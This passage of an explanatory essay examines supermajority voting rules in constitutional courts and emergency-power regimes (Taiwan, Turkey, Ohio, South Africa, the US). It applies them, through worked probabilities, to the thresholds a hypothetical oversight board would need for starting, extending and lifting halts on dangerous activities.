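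Georgia's parliament introduced a similar threshold in 2016, requiring the votes of six of the constitutional court's nine judges to strike down organic laws, the statutes that regulate the country's main institutions. As in Poland, it changed other rules on the court's procedure at the same time.

Taiwan's legislature left the country's constitutional court with too few justices to issue judgments. The terms of seven of the court's fifteen justices ended on 31 October 2024. On 20 December the opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, passed an amendment requiring at least ten justices to take part in a judgment and nine votes to strike down a law. Four days later they rejected all seven nominees for the empty seats, which left the court with eight justices, two short of the quorum. Kuo regards the amendment and the rejections as retaliation for rulings that had restricted the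 death penalty and struck down the legislature's new investigative powers.

The amendment's quorum applied to final judgments, the dissolution of political parties, and preliminary injunctions, the temporary orders with which a court can suspend a law while it considers the case. The court therefore lost its emergency powers along with its ordinary ones, though a majority of the sitting justices could still dismiss petitions. The quorum made an exception for conflicts of interest, so seven justices could decide a case if their eight colleagues had to stand aside, even though eight justices could not decide one if seven seats were empty.

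Fixed quorums have stopped other Taiwanese bodies, even without a supermajority rule. The Central Election Commission needed five members to meet but had only four until new appointments in March 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature approves Michael You as CEC chair, rejects 3 nominees* (2026). Vacancies had also kept the country's communications regulator from operating normally since August 2024, Focus Taiwan's *Executive Yuan nominates 7 to NCC amid ongoing deadlock* (2026) reported in July.

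### Courts that ruled on their own voting rules

When someone challenges a new voting rule before the court it binds, the judges have to decide whether the rule applies to their own vote on the challenge. Rivera León (2023), in *Judicial review of supermajority rules governing courts' own decision-making*, compares this to a pair of facing mirrors. If the judges disagree about which majority applies, they need a majority to settle that, and then they have to agree on which majority is enough to settle it.

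In 1996 Peru's court applied the 6-of-7 requirement to a challenge against that same requirement, which it upheld by four votes to three. The majority argued that a court, as an institution, acts only through the procedure the law lays down, so four or five judges who agree are not yet "the court". The dissenters replied that the rule favoured the defenders of a law, who needed only two votes while a challenger needed six. The challenge would also have failed under a simple majority, so the judges did not need to decide which rule applied, but they decided anyway.

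Poland's tribunal refused to apply the new rules. In 2016, sitting with twelve judges, it struck them down by ten votes to two, which satisfied the two-thirds requirement but not the thirteen-judge quorum. The tribunal reasoned that it could not base a judgment on the provisions it was reviewing, and that the constitution's phrase "a majority of votes" meant a simple majority. Rivera León points out that if the tribunal had found the rules valid, its own judgment would have broken them. A court can therefore safely refuse to apply the rules it is reviewing only if it already expects to strike them down.

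In Georgia, all nine judges voted against their supermajority rule, which met any possible threshold, so they never had to say which one applied. A unanimous vote is the simplest way to avoid that question, but no court can rely on getting one.

Three of Taiwan's eight sitting justices held that the amendment was valid until a properly constituted court ruled otherwise, and they stayed away from the proceedings. Their absence left too few justices to hear the case even under the old rule, which required two-thirds of the sitting justices, or six, to attend. The other five still struck down the amendment on 19 December 2025. In the second part of the article, Kuo explains how they reached a quorum. They held that the old rule governed the case, then compared the three absent justices to judges with a conflict of interest, whom the law leaves out of the total. That reduced the total to five,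 all of whom were present.

One of the five agreed with the result but called the comparison groundless. The objection is serious, because a quorum no longer restrains a majority that can remove boycotting colleagues from the total. With the total reduced to five, three votes would have been a majority on a court designed for fifteen. But the absent justices' position meant that a legislature could suspend a court indefinitely by changing its quorum and then refusing to fill its seats. The five defended their method as an answer to an extreme situation. A well-drafted rule should not leave members to choose between these two risks.

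According to the Taiwan Constitutional Court's *History*, the judgment rested on serious flaws in how the legislature passed the amendment and on a violation of the separation of powers. The judgment ended 417 days without a ruling on the merits of a case but didn't settle the dispute. The three absent justices declared the judgment void and a society of constitutional lawyers denounced it, while more than 1,000 academics and lawyers signed a petition supporting it. Four days before the judgment, the prime minister had cited the court's paralysis as a reason for refusing to countersign a bill he considered unconstitutional.

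The court has worked slowly since then. 劉 (2026) reported in *憲法法庭重啟3大法官缺席評議 司改會籲總統速補缺額* that it had issued about 20 judgments a year in 2022 and 2023, that almost 100 cases were waiting by January 2026, and that the Judicial Reform Foundation feared these could take more than six years to clear. In 聯合新聞網's *司法獨立下跌肇因憲法法庭停擺？王鴻薇：至今仍違法開會*, an opposition legislator who considers the five-justice court unlawful counted seven judgments by September. If a body in this position ordered a halt, the organisation would be tempted to ignore it.

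The rules that courts struck down in Poland, Georgia and Taiwan were all ordinary statutes, introduced after the courts had begun work. Peru's rule, which dated from its court's creation, survived. Rivera León suggests that judges accept a constraint more readily when they have never worked without it. Five or six cases are too few to establish this, especially as the later rules were also more openly hostile.

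A body reviewing its own voting rule must decide whether to apply that rule in the review. An outside reviewer avoids this problem. The US Supreme Court, for example, was not bound by Ohio's 6-of-7 rule when it upheld the rule in 1930. Another solution is to delay a new voting rule's entry into force so that the body can review it under the old one. Rivera León knows of no supermajority rule introduced this way, but a charter could easily require the delay.

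### Keeping enough members to decide

The remedies for missing members work against different kinds of absence.

| Remedy | Illness or travel | Conflict of interest | Expired term | Death or resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members stay until replaced | No | No | Yes | No |
| Postponing the vote | Yes | No | Only if a successor is near | Only if a successor is near |
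| Remote voting | Usually | No | No | No |

Substitutes can address the widest range of absences and vacancies. The supreme courts of Nebraska and North Dakota can call on retired judges or judges from lower courts, and absences have not hampered either court's supermajority rule. This system depends on having a pool of available substitutes. Czechoslovakia's constitutional court between the wars gave each judge only one personal substitute, and when both were unavailable the seat stayed empty. The court was eventually unable to meet for several years.

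A substitute can help even if she is a poorer judge of cases than the member she replaces. Suppose two substitutes join the five remaining members of the board, and each votes to halt in only 60 per cent of warranted cases and in 30 per cent of unwarranted ones. Under the five-vote rule, the chance that the board halts when it should rises from 17 to 58 per cent, and it still halts in less than 1 per cent of unwarranted cases. The greater risk is that whoever picks the substitutes can determine the result. A fixed order of substitutes, published before any case arises, removes most of that discretion.

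Letting members stay until their successors arrive would have kept all fifteen justices on Taiwan's court. Peru uses this rule, and some of its judges have served for almost three extra years. The rule can delay appointments, because politicians who like the existing members have little reason to agree on new ones. It also doesn't fill seats left by resignations, such as the one in Mexico. The Dominican Republic adds a procedure for replacing members within two months.

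A nomination deadline does not ensure that a seat is filled unless its passing triggers a further step, such as an automatic appointment from a reserve list. Taiwan's amendment required the president to nominate replacements within two months. He submitted seven names in March 2025, and the legislature rejected them all in July. By May 2026 he had not proposed anyone else, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker, Presidential Office chief clash over grand justice vacancies* (2026).

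Multi-member bodies commonly postpone votes when time allows. Mexican judges informally agreed to wait for a temporarily absent colleague if a vote fell one short of eight. Peru's early tribunal could have done the same but often voted on contentious cases with members missing, and a full bench would probably have changed some of the results. An emergency board can seldom wait safely for an absent member unless the activity is stopped in the meantime.

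Remote voting is the cheapest and quickest remedy for absences. After the Covid-19 pandemic, Mexico's court continued to let judges on leave join by video while their colleagues sat in the courtroom. A board that may have to act within hours should allow remote voting from the start, test the connection regularly, and keep a list of substitutes for absences that remote voting can't solve.

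## Separate thresholds for starting, extending and lifting a halt

Whether a halt continues depends on the rules for extending and lifting it, so a charter may need separate voting thresholds for starting, extending and lifting a halt.

### One board under three rules

Suppose a board of seven has suspended an activity and reviews the suspension every two months. At each review, every member has a 0.6 probability of favouring the suspension, independent of her colleagues' views and her own earlier votes.

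If four members must vote to renew the suspension at each review, it has a 71 per cent chance of surviving one review and a 36 per cent chance of surviving three (0.71³). If it instead stands until five members vote to lift it, it continues whenever at least three favour it, so its chances rise to 90 per cent for one review and 74 per cent for three. If renewal takes four votes at the first review, five at the second and six at the third, the chances of renewal are 71, 42 and 16 per cent, and the suspension has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving all three.

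Real members' views persist from one review to the next, so reversals are rarer than this. The table adds a case in which each member has an 80 per cent chance of keeping her previous view and otherwise forms a new one, and a case in which nobody changes her mind.

| Rule | New views at every review | Members usually keep their view | Views never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes renew | 36% | 58% | 71% |
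| Stands until five vote to lift | 74% | 84% | 90% |
| Four, then five, then six votes renew | 5% | 15% | 16% |

Under the escalating threshold, most halts end even if no member changes her mind, so a drafter who chooses it is deciding in advance that most halts should be short.

### The gap between starting and lifting

If a board of n members needs k votes to start a halt and m votes to lift it, then k + m − n members must change their minds to lift a halt that passed with exactly k votes. The same number must change their minds to reimpose a halt that the board lifted with exactly m votes. On a board of seven, that is one member if both thresholds are four votes and three members if both are five.

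This gap works like the one in a thermostat, which turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping. Suppose a body has seven members, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a halt at each monthly meeting, whatever their earlier view. If four votes can start or lift a halt, the body would do one or the other at half of its meetings, or six times a year on average. Requiring five votes for both decisions would reduce this to 2.7 times a year, and requiring six would reduce it to less than once a year.

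The gap also keeps mistaken halts in place. Under the four-vote rule, 58 per cent of halts by the board in the error-cost calculations are justified. The last column shows the errors made at the first review per 1,000 original cases, measured in wrongful halts, with a missed halt counted as 20. These figures assume that each member votes only on evidence gathered since the halt began, and that this evidence is as reliable as the original.

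| Votes needed to lift (of 7) | Wrongful halts lifted | Justified halts lifted by mistake | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 111 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 2.9% | 30 |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.4% | 17 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.02% | 25 |

The best rule for this board is four votes to start a halt and six to lift it. Before any vote, a case has only a 5 per cent chance of warranting a halt. Once four members have voted for one, the chance is more than half, so lifting a halt should take stronger evidence than starting it. If a needless halt and a missed one were equally harmful, the same calculation would give five votes to start and five to lift.

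When lifting a halt takes six votes, 42 per cent of wrongful halts remain in place after the first review. If members have fresh evidence at each review, only about 8 per cent remain after three. But a halt often stops the activity from producing the data that would show it to be safe, and members who relied on a faulty test report may keep relying on it. In either case, a second review mostly repeats the first vote, so a high lifting threshold can keep a mistaken halt in place indefinitely. A charter that sets a high threshold should also specify what new evidence the board will collect during the halt and who will pay for it.

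Empty seats make this worse, since two vacancies make lifting impossible if it takes six of seven votes on a full-membership count.

### Thresholds that rise with each extension

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known escalating threshold in 2004, for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. A president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A majority vote would keep the emergency in force for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. He repeated the plan in The American Prospect, a political magazine, and added that he had no stake in the particular details.

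He argues that detaining someone without ordinary evidence for six months does far more damage than detaining them for a week, so each extension needs a stronger justification. He also argues that each vote forces a public debate, and that as the threshold rises, a smaller opposition can end the emergency. This gives a president a reason to use the powers sparingly from the start. Legislators who were afraid to vote against the first declaration can support it, then refuse the third extension without looking weak.

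That last step works only if enough legislators are willing to vote no. Ackerman counted 115 members of the House who sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of a set of votes in the Congress that sat after the attacks of September 2001. Blocking an 80 per cent threshold takes 88 of the 435 members, so his count suggests there would have been enough, though voting with a lobby group on an ordinary bill is easier than voting to end an emergency.

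Two details of Ackerman's plan matter for any board that copies it. Needing opposition votes gives the executive a strong incentive to hide embarrassing facts, so he would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and full access to documents. After an emergency expired, he would also lower the threshold for declaring a new one on the same timetable by which it had risen. Otherwise a government that failed to get 80 per cent could let the emergency lapse and declare another by simple majority the next day.

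Other constitutional lawyers objected to the plan, and The Yale Law Journal introduced the exchange in *The Constitution in Times of Emergency* (2004). *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge 2004) opposed a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole 2004) concentrated on preventive detention, which Cole called the plan's blind spot. *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman 2004), one of the replies, presents the plan as a defence against permanent damage to fundamental rights. An objection like Cole's is hard to meet by adjusting the percentages, because a rising threshold limits how long a power lasts but has little effect on what officials do with it in the first two months.

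Escalating thresholds pose a different problem for a board that halts dangerous activities. Ackerman designed them for a panic that fades, but a crack in a reactor vessel is as dangerous at the third review as at the first. If each member of the board of seven votes to renew a justified halt 70 per cent of the time, the halt has a 67 per cent chance of surviving three reviews that each require four votes. That chance falls to 19 per cent if the reviews require four, five and six votes. Escalation adds little protection against wrongful halts if the reviews bring in new evidence, because the four-vote rule already ends 97 per cent of such halts at the first review.

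A rising threshold makes more sense if the harm of a wrongful halt grows as it continues, as it does for a company that can survive two months without revenue but not eight. By the error-cost formula, one extra vote is worth requiring each time the harm of a wrongful extension, relative to the harm of failing to extend a halt that is still needed, rises about ninefold. A rising threshold also makes sense if the drafter fears that members will renew a halt out of habit or self-interest.

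Small boards can't reproduce Ackerman's steps exactly. On a board of seven, a majority is four votes, 60 and 70 per cent both round up to five, and 80 per cent rounds up to six, so the threshold doesn't rise at the third extension. A drafter who wants a steady increase has to specify vote counts in the charter instead of percentages.

### South Africa's two steps

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Under section 37, as reproduced by Acts Online, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Each extension can last up to three months. The same section, as reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*, also requires the Assembly to hold a public debate before it votes on an extension and allows courts to rule on the validity of the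 declaration and of each extension.

The percentages apply to all members, so in an Assembly of 400 an extension after the first needs 240 votes. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. After the 2024 election it held 159 and would have needed a broad coalition. Ackerman welcomed the provision but wanted more steps above 60 per cent, because how much that threshold constrains a governing party depends on how many seats it holds.

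During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government relied on the Disaster Management Act instead of section 37, so section 37's thresholds never applied. The Act let a minister extend a "state of disaster" by a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and the state of disaster lasted about two years. An escalating threshold restrains only the power it is attached to, so the drafters of a charter that makes halts hard to extend should check whether the same officials could achieve a similar result another way.

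Some constitutions don't escalate the threshold for extensions. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, as often as it likes, and when Ackerman wrote in 2004 the country had been in one since its foundation in 1948. Poland limits an emergency to ninety days, with a single extension of sixty. Ackerman thought that a fixed end date like this invites officials to break the law if the danger lasts longer.

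### One person to start, two-thirds to stop

The US president can declare a national emergency and renew it each year without Congress's approval. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of each house, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not use such votes to bind the executive. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house.

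The two-thirds threshold for ending emergencies was a side effect of a ruling on another issue, and Congress never considered whether it was the right number. It made emergencies harder to end than to start, although the original design had made both easy.

The effect became clear in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. On 26 March the House tried to override the veto and voted 248 to 181 in favor, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both houses passed a second resolution in September, and Trump vetoed it too. The Senate's attempt to override that veto in October failed by seven votes, with 53 in favor and 36 against. The emergency continued until a new president ended it on his first day in office, in January 2021.

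Majorities in both houses had twice voted to end the border emergency. Whether the emergency was wrongful depends on the facts at the border, but the case shows that a high threshold for lifting can keep a decision in force even when most of the body that reviews it wants it ended. Germany's constitution, by contrast, makes a "state of defence" against armed attack harder to declare than to end. Declaring one takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, while majorities of the two chambers can end it.

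### How members vote when a halt will be hard to lift

The calculations so far assume that members would vote the same way under any thresholds. But a member who expects a halt to be hard to lift has a reason to vote against starting it, even if she thinks a short one is needed.

Suppose a worrying test result justifies a one-month halt. The halt brings a benefit of 2 units in the first month and a loss of 1 unit in each later month. If it expires after a month, a board member votes for it. If lifting it takes six of seven votes and she expects two cautious colleagues to hold out for another three months, its total value is 2 − 3 = −1, and she votes against it. The board can therefore fail to impose any halt, even though all seven members might have agreed to one lasting a month.

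Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analysed a general form of this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their model, players' preferences shift over time, and each agreement stays in force until the players agree on something else. Players disagree more often than their current preferences alone would make them, because each holds out for the default that will suit her in future disputes. More disagreement makes each default last longer, which gives players more reason to defend it. If the players are patient enough, they may stop agreeing to any change, even if their preferences are nearly the same.

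In a 2011 version, Dziuda and Loeper extended the model to groups of any size. The bias disappears under simple majority, because the member with the deciding vote can undo today's choice as soon as she wants to. It grows as the rule requires more members to agree. The thermostat comparison therefore leaves out a drawback of setting different thresholds for starting and lifting a halt. The gap prevents flip-flopping by making decisions last, but members respond by voting less on the present evidence and more to protect their future position.

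Making a decision easier to take than to reverse can also make it less likely. Dziuda and Loeper give the example of the US budget process, in which the Senate needs 60 per cent of the votes to pass some measures that increase the deficit, but only a majority to reduce it. A legislator who favours spending knows that any cut will be hard to reverse, so she resists cuts she would otherwise accept, and the rule may hinder deficit reduction. Similarly, a board that can halt with three votes but needs six to resume may halt less often than the rule's drafters expect, because its less cautious members will oppose halts they mildly favour.

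Their remedy is to fix the default in advance, for example with a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless members renew it. In the model, this makes the group better off when the shocks that affect everyone are temporary and don't recur. If they do recur, the default may have to depend on circumstances. A charter could make a halt lapse once the activity passes a named safety test, so that members who vote for the halt know what will end it.

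This theoretical result concerns members whose interests differ. A board whose members care only about getting the facts right would have less reason to bargain over defaults. The result still weakens the case for the six-vote lifting rule calculated above, because that calculation assumed that members vote on their evidence alone. Setting halts to expire unless four members vote to renew them avoids most of the problem, but a dangerous activity will then restart if the board fails to act or misses a meeting.

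### Choosing between kinds of halt

A board that can only choose between halting and continuing can reverse itself only if a member changes their mind. If it can choose between several halts of different lengths or scope, it may keep replacing one with another even though no member has changed their mind.

Suppose the board is considering seven versions of a halt, arranged in a circle. Each of the seven members has a different favourite and ranks the rest in the order they follow it around the circle. Whichever version is in force, six members prefer the one just before it. Even if any change required six votes, the board could therefore cycle through the versions forever. Only a unanimity rule is certain to prevent this, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) point out for elections in general in *On 64%-Majority Rule*.

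They then show that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. Their argument treats proposals and people's ideals as points in space, and assumes that everyone prefers whichever proposal is closer to her ideal. A straight boundary then separates the people who prefer one proposal from those who prefer the other. If the ideals are spread evenly over a region without gaps or hollows, any boundary through the average ideal leaves more than 1/e of the population, about 36.8 per cent, on each side. At most 63.2 per cent can therefore prefer a rival proposal to the average ideal, so no rival can defeat it under a 64 per cent threshold. If people disagree along only two dimensions, at most five-ninths, or about 56 per cent, can prefer a rival.

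Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved the result under much weaker conditions, but these still exclude a population split into opposing camps. The result is of limited use for a seven-member board, which is too small to have a smooth spread of opinion and may well form two camps if four members represent regulators and three represent companies. Five of seven is the smallest majority above 64 per cent, but the theorem doesn't justify choosing it for a body this size. A simpler way to avoid such cycles is to limit the options, for instance by fixing every halt at sixty days and letting members vote only for or against it.

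### Who can change the thresholds

If four members can amend the charter, they can get around a five-vote threshold for lifting a halt by first reducing it to four. California's rules for school bonds had this weakness. Until 2000 a bond needed two-thirds of the votes in a local election, but a statewide majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, too little to approve a bond under either rule.

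Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, asked which voting rules are *self-stable*, meaning that no alternative has enough support to replace the rule in a vote held under that rule. In their model, members choose the threshold before they know which side they will be on in later votes, and each has her own probability of wanting a change.

In one example, five members have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16 of wanting change. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three, and the fifth prefers four. No threshold lasts. If the threshold is four, the first four members lower it to three. If it is three, the first three lower it to two. If it is two, the last two have enough votes to raise it again.

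The solution is a separate, higher threshold for changing the rules. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for amendments, is always self-stable. The more common combination of a majority for decisions and two-thirds for amendments is not always self-stable. They also show that if all members are equally likely to want change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule for a body with an odd number of members. This holds even if all the members are very conservative, because each expects to be on the larger side in most votes.

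Members of an oversight board usually judge evidence rather than pursue preferences, so the model doesn't predict which thresholds they would choose. But the California problem arises whatever their motives. Amending any threshold should require at least as many votes as the highest threshold in the charter, or the power to amend should belong to someone else. Requiring unanimity for amendments would be risky for a new board, because a single member could block the correction of a badly chosen threshold.

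### Whether narrow decisions are reversed more often

Direct evidence on halts is lacking, but political scientists have studied a related question in the US Supreme Court. The Court decides by simple majority and can overrule its own precedents, but it rarely does. Pew Research Center found that of the 29,202 rulings since 1789, 236 overturned an earlier one (under 1 per cent), as did 21 of the 1,471 rulings in the 2005 to 2024 terms.

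*Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) illustrates why a narrow vote might matter. In that case, the US Supreme Court overruled two decisions, from 1987 and 1989, about evidence in death-penalty trials. Chief Justice Rehnquist noted that both had passed "by the narrowest of margins". Justice Marshall replied in dissent that only the court's membership had changed, since two members of the earlier majorities had retired. Both explanations can be true, because one new justice can reverse a decision that passed by five votes to four. A unanimous decision would survive even if four justices were replaced by opponents of it.

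To separate such influences, Spriggs and Hansford (2002), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, followed 5,971 decisions from the 1946 to 1995 terms, 97 of which the court had overruled by the end of the period. For each year, they estimated the risk that a decision not yet overruled would be overruled. This let them include decisions that the court never overruled, which most earlier studies had left out. They hypothesized that bare-majority decisions would be at greater risk and unanimous ones at less.

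The study found that a precedent was more likely to be overruled when the current court was ideologically distant from it or had already treated it negatively, and less likely when it interpreted a statute instead of the constitution. Some characteristics of the decision itself also had an effect. Ideology is an important confounder because politically divisive cases tend both to split the justices and to be challenged when the court's membership changes. A simple comparison of decisions with narrow and wide majorities would therefore attribute some of the risk from political divisiveness to the closeness of the vote.

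*Standing the Test of Time* (Benjamin and Desmarais, 2012) gives the clearest result on the size of the majority. Later courts were less likely to treat a decision negatively if more justices had joined the majority, or if a majority of the same size was more ideologically varied. The study covered the 1953 to 2001 terms and used a commercial citation service that records whether later courts overruled, criticised, questioned or followed each decision.

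Benjamin and Desmarais can't tell whether later judges respect a broad majority as a signal or find less to criticise in an opinion that its author had to moderate. Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the question. When a legal question divides good judges five to four, later judges may be more likely to think the first answer was wrong, and requiring a sixth vote wouldn't make the question easier.

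All the decisions in these studies needed only a majority, so the studies compare the votes decisions received, not the votes a rule required. A higher threshold would remove the narrow decisions and also change how justices bargain, which depends on how many colleagues they need. Forrest Maltzman and colleagues, whose work Benjamin and Desmarais cite, found that opinion authors had a 90 per cent chance of circulating another draft when they did not yet have a majority, compared with 69 per cent once they had one. Rehnquist said that making concessions once he had a majority would be "leaving cash on the table". If a court required six votes, authors would presumably keep making concessions until they had six, and the more moderate opinions that resulted might last longer.

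Members of an oversight board deciding only whether to stop an activity have fewer concessions to offer each other, though they can trade their support for a shorter halt or narrower conditions. The board also reviews its decision weeks after the original vote, when its members are usually the same, so it faces less risk from the kind of turnover that led the Court to overrule two decisions in *Payne*.

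## What courts that need more than a majority have done

A high threshold changes an outcome only when more than half of a body's members vote to act but fall short of the threshold. Courts provide the best record of these *blocked majorities* because many publish how their judges voted. Striking down a law is close to a halt, since the law stops applying, while closing a political party is a dissolution.

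### Closing political parties

*Dissolution of Political Parties by the Constitutional Court in Turkey* (Algan, 2011) reports that the court had closed 28 parties by 2011, 17 of them between 1990 and 1999. One of them, the United Communist Party, faced a closure case ten days after it was founded, and the court treated the word "communist" in its name as sufficient grounds to close it. Until 2001, a simple majority of the judges could close a party. Parliament, whose members nearly all belonged to parties, then raised the threshold, and a referendum in 2010 raised it again.

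| Rule | Votes needed to close a party | Share of the court | Judges who can block closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2001: simple majority | 6 of 11 | 55% | 6 |
| From 2001: three-fifths | 7 of 11 | 64% | 5 |
| From 2010: two-thirds | 12 of 17 | 71% | 6 |

The July 2008 vote on the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) took place under the middle rule. Ten of the eleven judges found that the party had become a focus of activities against the secular republic. Six voted to close it, four voted to cut its state funding, and one wanted no sanction. Under the earlier rule, those six votes would have closed a party that had recently won 47 per cent of the vote.

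Algan credits the party's survival to the higher threshold rather than to any change in the court's attitude. The vote count supports this, but the 2001 reform had also introduced a milder penalty, the funding cut. Without it, the four judges who chose the cut would have had to either close the party or let it off, and any one of them could have supplied the seventh vote. The judges also knew that six votes wouldn't be enough, and one of the six might have hesitated if his vote had been certain to bring down the government.

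Parliament had earlier tried to restrain the court by tightening the legal standard. From 1995 the constitution allowed the court to close a party for its activities only if the party had "become a centre" of forbidden activities. Parliament twice defined that phrase in ordinary legislation, and the court annulled both definitions, in 1998 and 2000. In 2001 Parliament put a definition into the constitution itself, which the court had very little power to review. The legal scholar Kemal Gözler, quoted by Algan, thought this pointless because judges who want to close a party can find twenty conditions satisfied as easily as one. A voting threshold leaves judges less room for interpretation than a legal definition does.

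Closures became much rarer after 2001, but the threshold explains only part of the decline. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Turkey in all but one of the closures brought before it, and the Turkish court had begun to ask whether a party posed a "clear and present danger" to democracy. Algan reviews two recent cases besides the AKP's. In January 2008 the court spared the Rights and Freedoms Party, treating its proposals on the Kurdish question as free speech. It later voted unanimously to close the Democratic Society Party for supporting the PKK, an armed Kurdish group, so no threshold could have prevented that closure.

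The rules for bringing a case matter as well as the number of votes needed to decide it. The Venice Commission (2009), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found in its *Opinion on the Constitutional and Legal Provisions Relevant to the Prohibition of Political Parties* that Turkey had a very long list of grounds for closing a party and a very low bar for bringing a case. The ordinary public prosecutor could file one without any political check. The Commission concluded that no other European state's procedures would have allowed a comparable case against an elected governing party. In 2010 the Turkish parliament rejected a proposal to require the prosecutor to get a parliamentary commission's consent before filing a case.

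Germany also requires a supermajority to ban a party. Rivera León cites a German study by Roman Kaiser, which reports that legal scholars there see a ban as similar to criminal punishment. That would explain the wish for more than a bare majority. Germany banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, far fewer bans than in Turkey. But only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban, and the constitutional court demands strong proof that a party is pursuing a fixed plan to fight the democratic order. Anti-democratic opinions are not enough. Because so few cases reach a vote, it is hard to judge the threshold's effect from the German record.

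### Ohio's judges and the six-vote rule

The longest dispute over a court's voting threshold took place in Ohio. Many delegates to the state's 1912 constitutional convention were angry with judges who had struck down labour laws, such as limits on working hours. Hiram Peck, a former judge, proposed requiring the state's supreme court to be unanimous to strike down a law. The convention decided that all but one of the judges had to agree, which meant six of seven.

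One opponent, a delegate named Worthington, asked Peck how many laws the court had struck down and how many of those decisions were wrong. Peck had no figures. In 1931 the scholar F. R. Aumann put the number of laws struck down at 200 or more, but counting the wrong decisions would have required agreement about what the constitution meant.

Ohio's rule first affected a case in 1918. In 1926 it worked as its supporters had hoped, keeping regulations on workers' compensation in force although five of the seven judges voted against them. It also had effects nobody had argued for. Until 1944 Ohio had no substitutes for absent judges, so the court could not strike down any law if two were missing. In a 1922 case, three judges declined to take part for personal reasons, and the court let the lower court's judgment stand because too few judges were left to reverse it.

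The judges resented the rule, and in one opinion they complained that it made them look "ridiculous" to the courts of other states. They found several ways round it:

- In 1921 a bare majority declared a provision "null and void" and avoided the word "unconstitutional". The chief justice called this a transgression of the constitution.
- In 1927 the court decided that city ordinances were not "laws", so a simple majority could strike them down.
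- In 1928 four judges wanted to strike down a statute and two did not. The two voted with the four anyway, which made six, although they believed that part of the statute was valid.
- In 1968, after Ohio had voted to repeal the rule, the court stopped applying it before the date on which the repeal was due to take effect.

The third method is the hardest for an outsider to detect, and it is known only because the chief justice admitted it. In statistics on the rule, that case would look like one in which the judges easily reached the required number.

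Part of the trouble came from an exception to the rule. If an appeals court had already found a law unconstitutional, the supreme court could confirm the finding by simple majority. The same law could therefore be void in one district and valid in another, depending on how the local appeals court had ruled. Peck accepted the exception because he thought the convention would agree to nothing stronger.

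Over 56 years, the six-vote rule determined the outcome of 17 cases. The most famous was that of Dollree Mapp, who was convicted under Ohio's obscenity law. A majority of the state supreme court's judges thought the law unconstitutional, but fewer than the six needed to strike it down. Mapp appealed to the US Supreme Court, which reversed her conviction in 1961 because the evidence came from an illegal search, rather than on the obscenity law. *Mapp v. Ohio* became a landmark on police searches, but the case might never have reached the US Supreme Court if four votes had been enough to strike down the Ohio law.

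### Near misses in North Dakota and Nebraska

Similar rules in two other states caused much less friction. North Dakota's voters approved a 4-of-5 rule in 1918, and Nebraska adopted its 5-of-7 rule two years later. Both states replace absent judges, and neither copied Ohio's exception. North Dakota has had fewer than ten blocked majorities in more than a century. Nebraska had none in its first 48 years under the rule and six by 2022.

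In some of these cases, judges helped a law survive without defending it. In 2014 North Dakota's court considered a ban on most abortions after about the fifth or sixth week of pregnancy. Three judges thought the ban violated the federal constitution as the US Supreme Court then interpreted it. The chief justice disagreed, and the fifth judge said that nobody had properly raised the federal question. Striking down the ban required four votes, so it survived in the state court even though only one judge had defended it on the federal question.

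In Nebraska the following year, four judges wanted to strike down a law that let oil companies get pipeline routes approved by the governor instead of the state's Public Service Commission. The other three said the plaintiffs had no right to sue and gave no opinion on the law itself. The law survived even though no judge had found it constitutional. The four argued that a simple majority should settle such preliminary questions, after which all seven would have to vote on the law. The three replied that the constitution requires five judges to agree on the outcome, whatever their reasons.

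An oversight board could face the same dispute if some members want a halt and others say the case is outside the board's powers. If the threshold is a share of the full membership, refusing to consider the danger has the same effect as considering it and finding the activity safe. A charter can avoid this by having a majority decide whether the board may hear the case, then requiring every member to vote on the halt.

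Blocked majorities can also leave it unclear whose reasoning others should follow. A 1967 Nebraska law seemed to oblige a state board to sell school land to anyone who offered the appraised price. Four judges found this unconstitutional. The other three upheld the law by reading it to let the board refuse a low bid. All seven therefore opposed forced sales at the appraised price, and the law stayed in force on the minority's reading. When the question returned in a later case, the majority accepted that the law was valid but rejected that reading, the only basis on which it had been upheld.

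North Dakota's judges have sometimes ruled for the person before them while leaving the law in force. In 1977, three of the five judges thought a law that let an official send women prisoners to other states was unconstitutional. They lacked the fourth vote needed to strike it down, but they ruled that one prisoner's transfer had violated her right to a fair procedure. For her, the result was much the same as if they had struck down the law.

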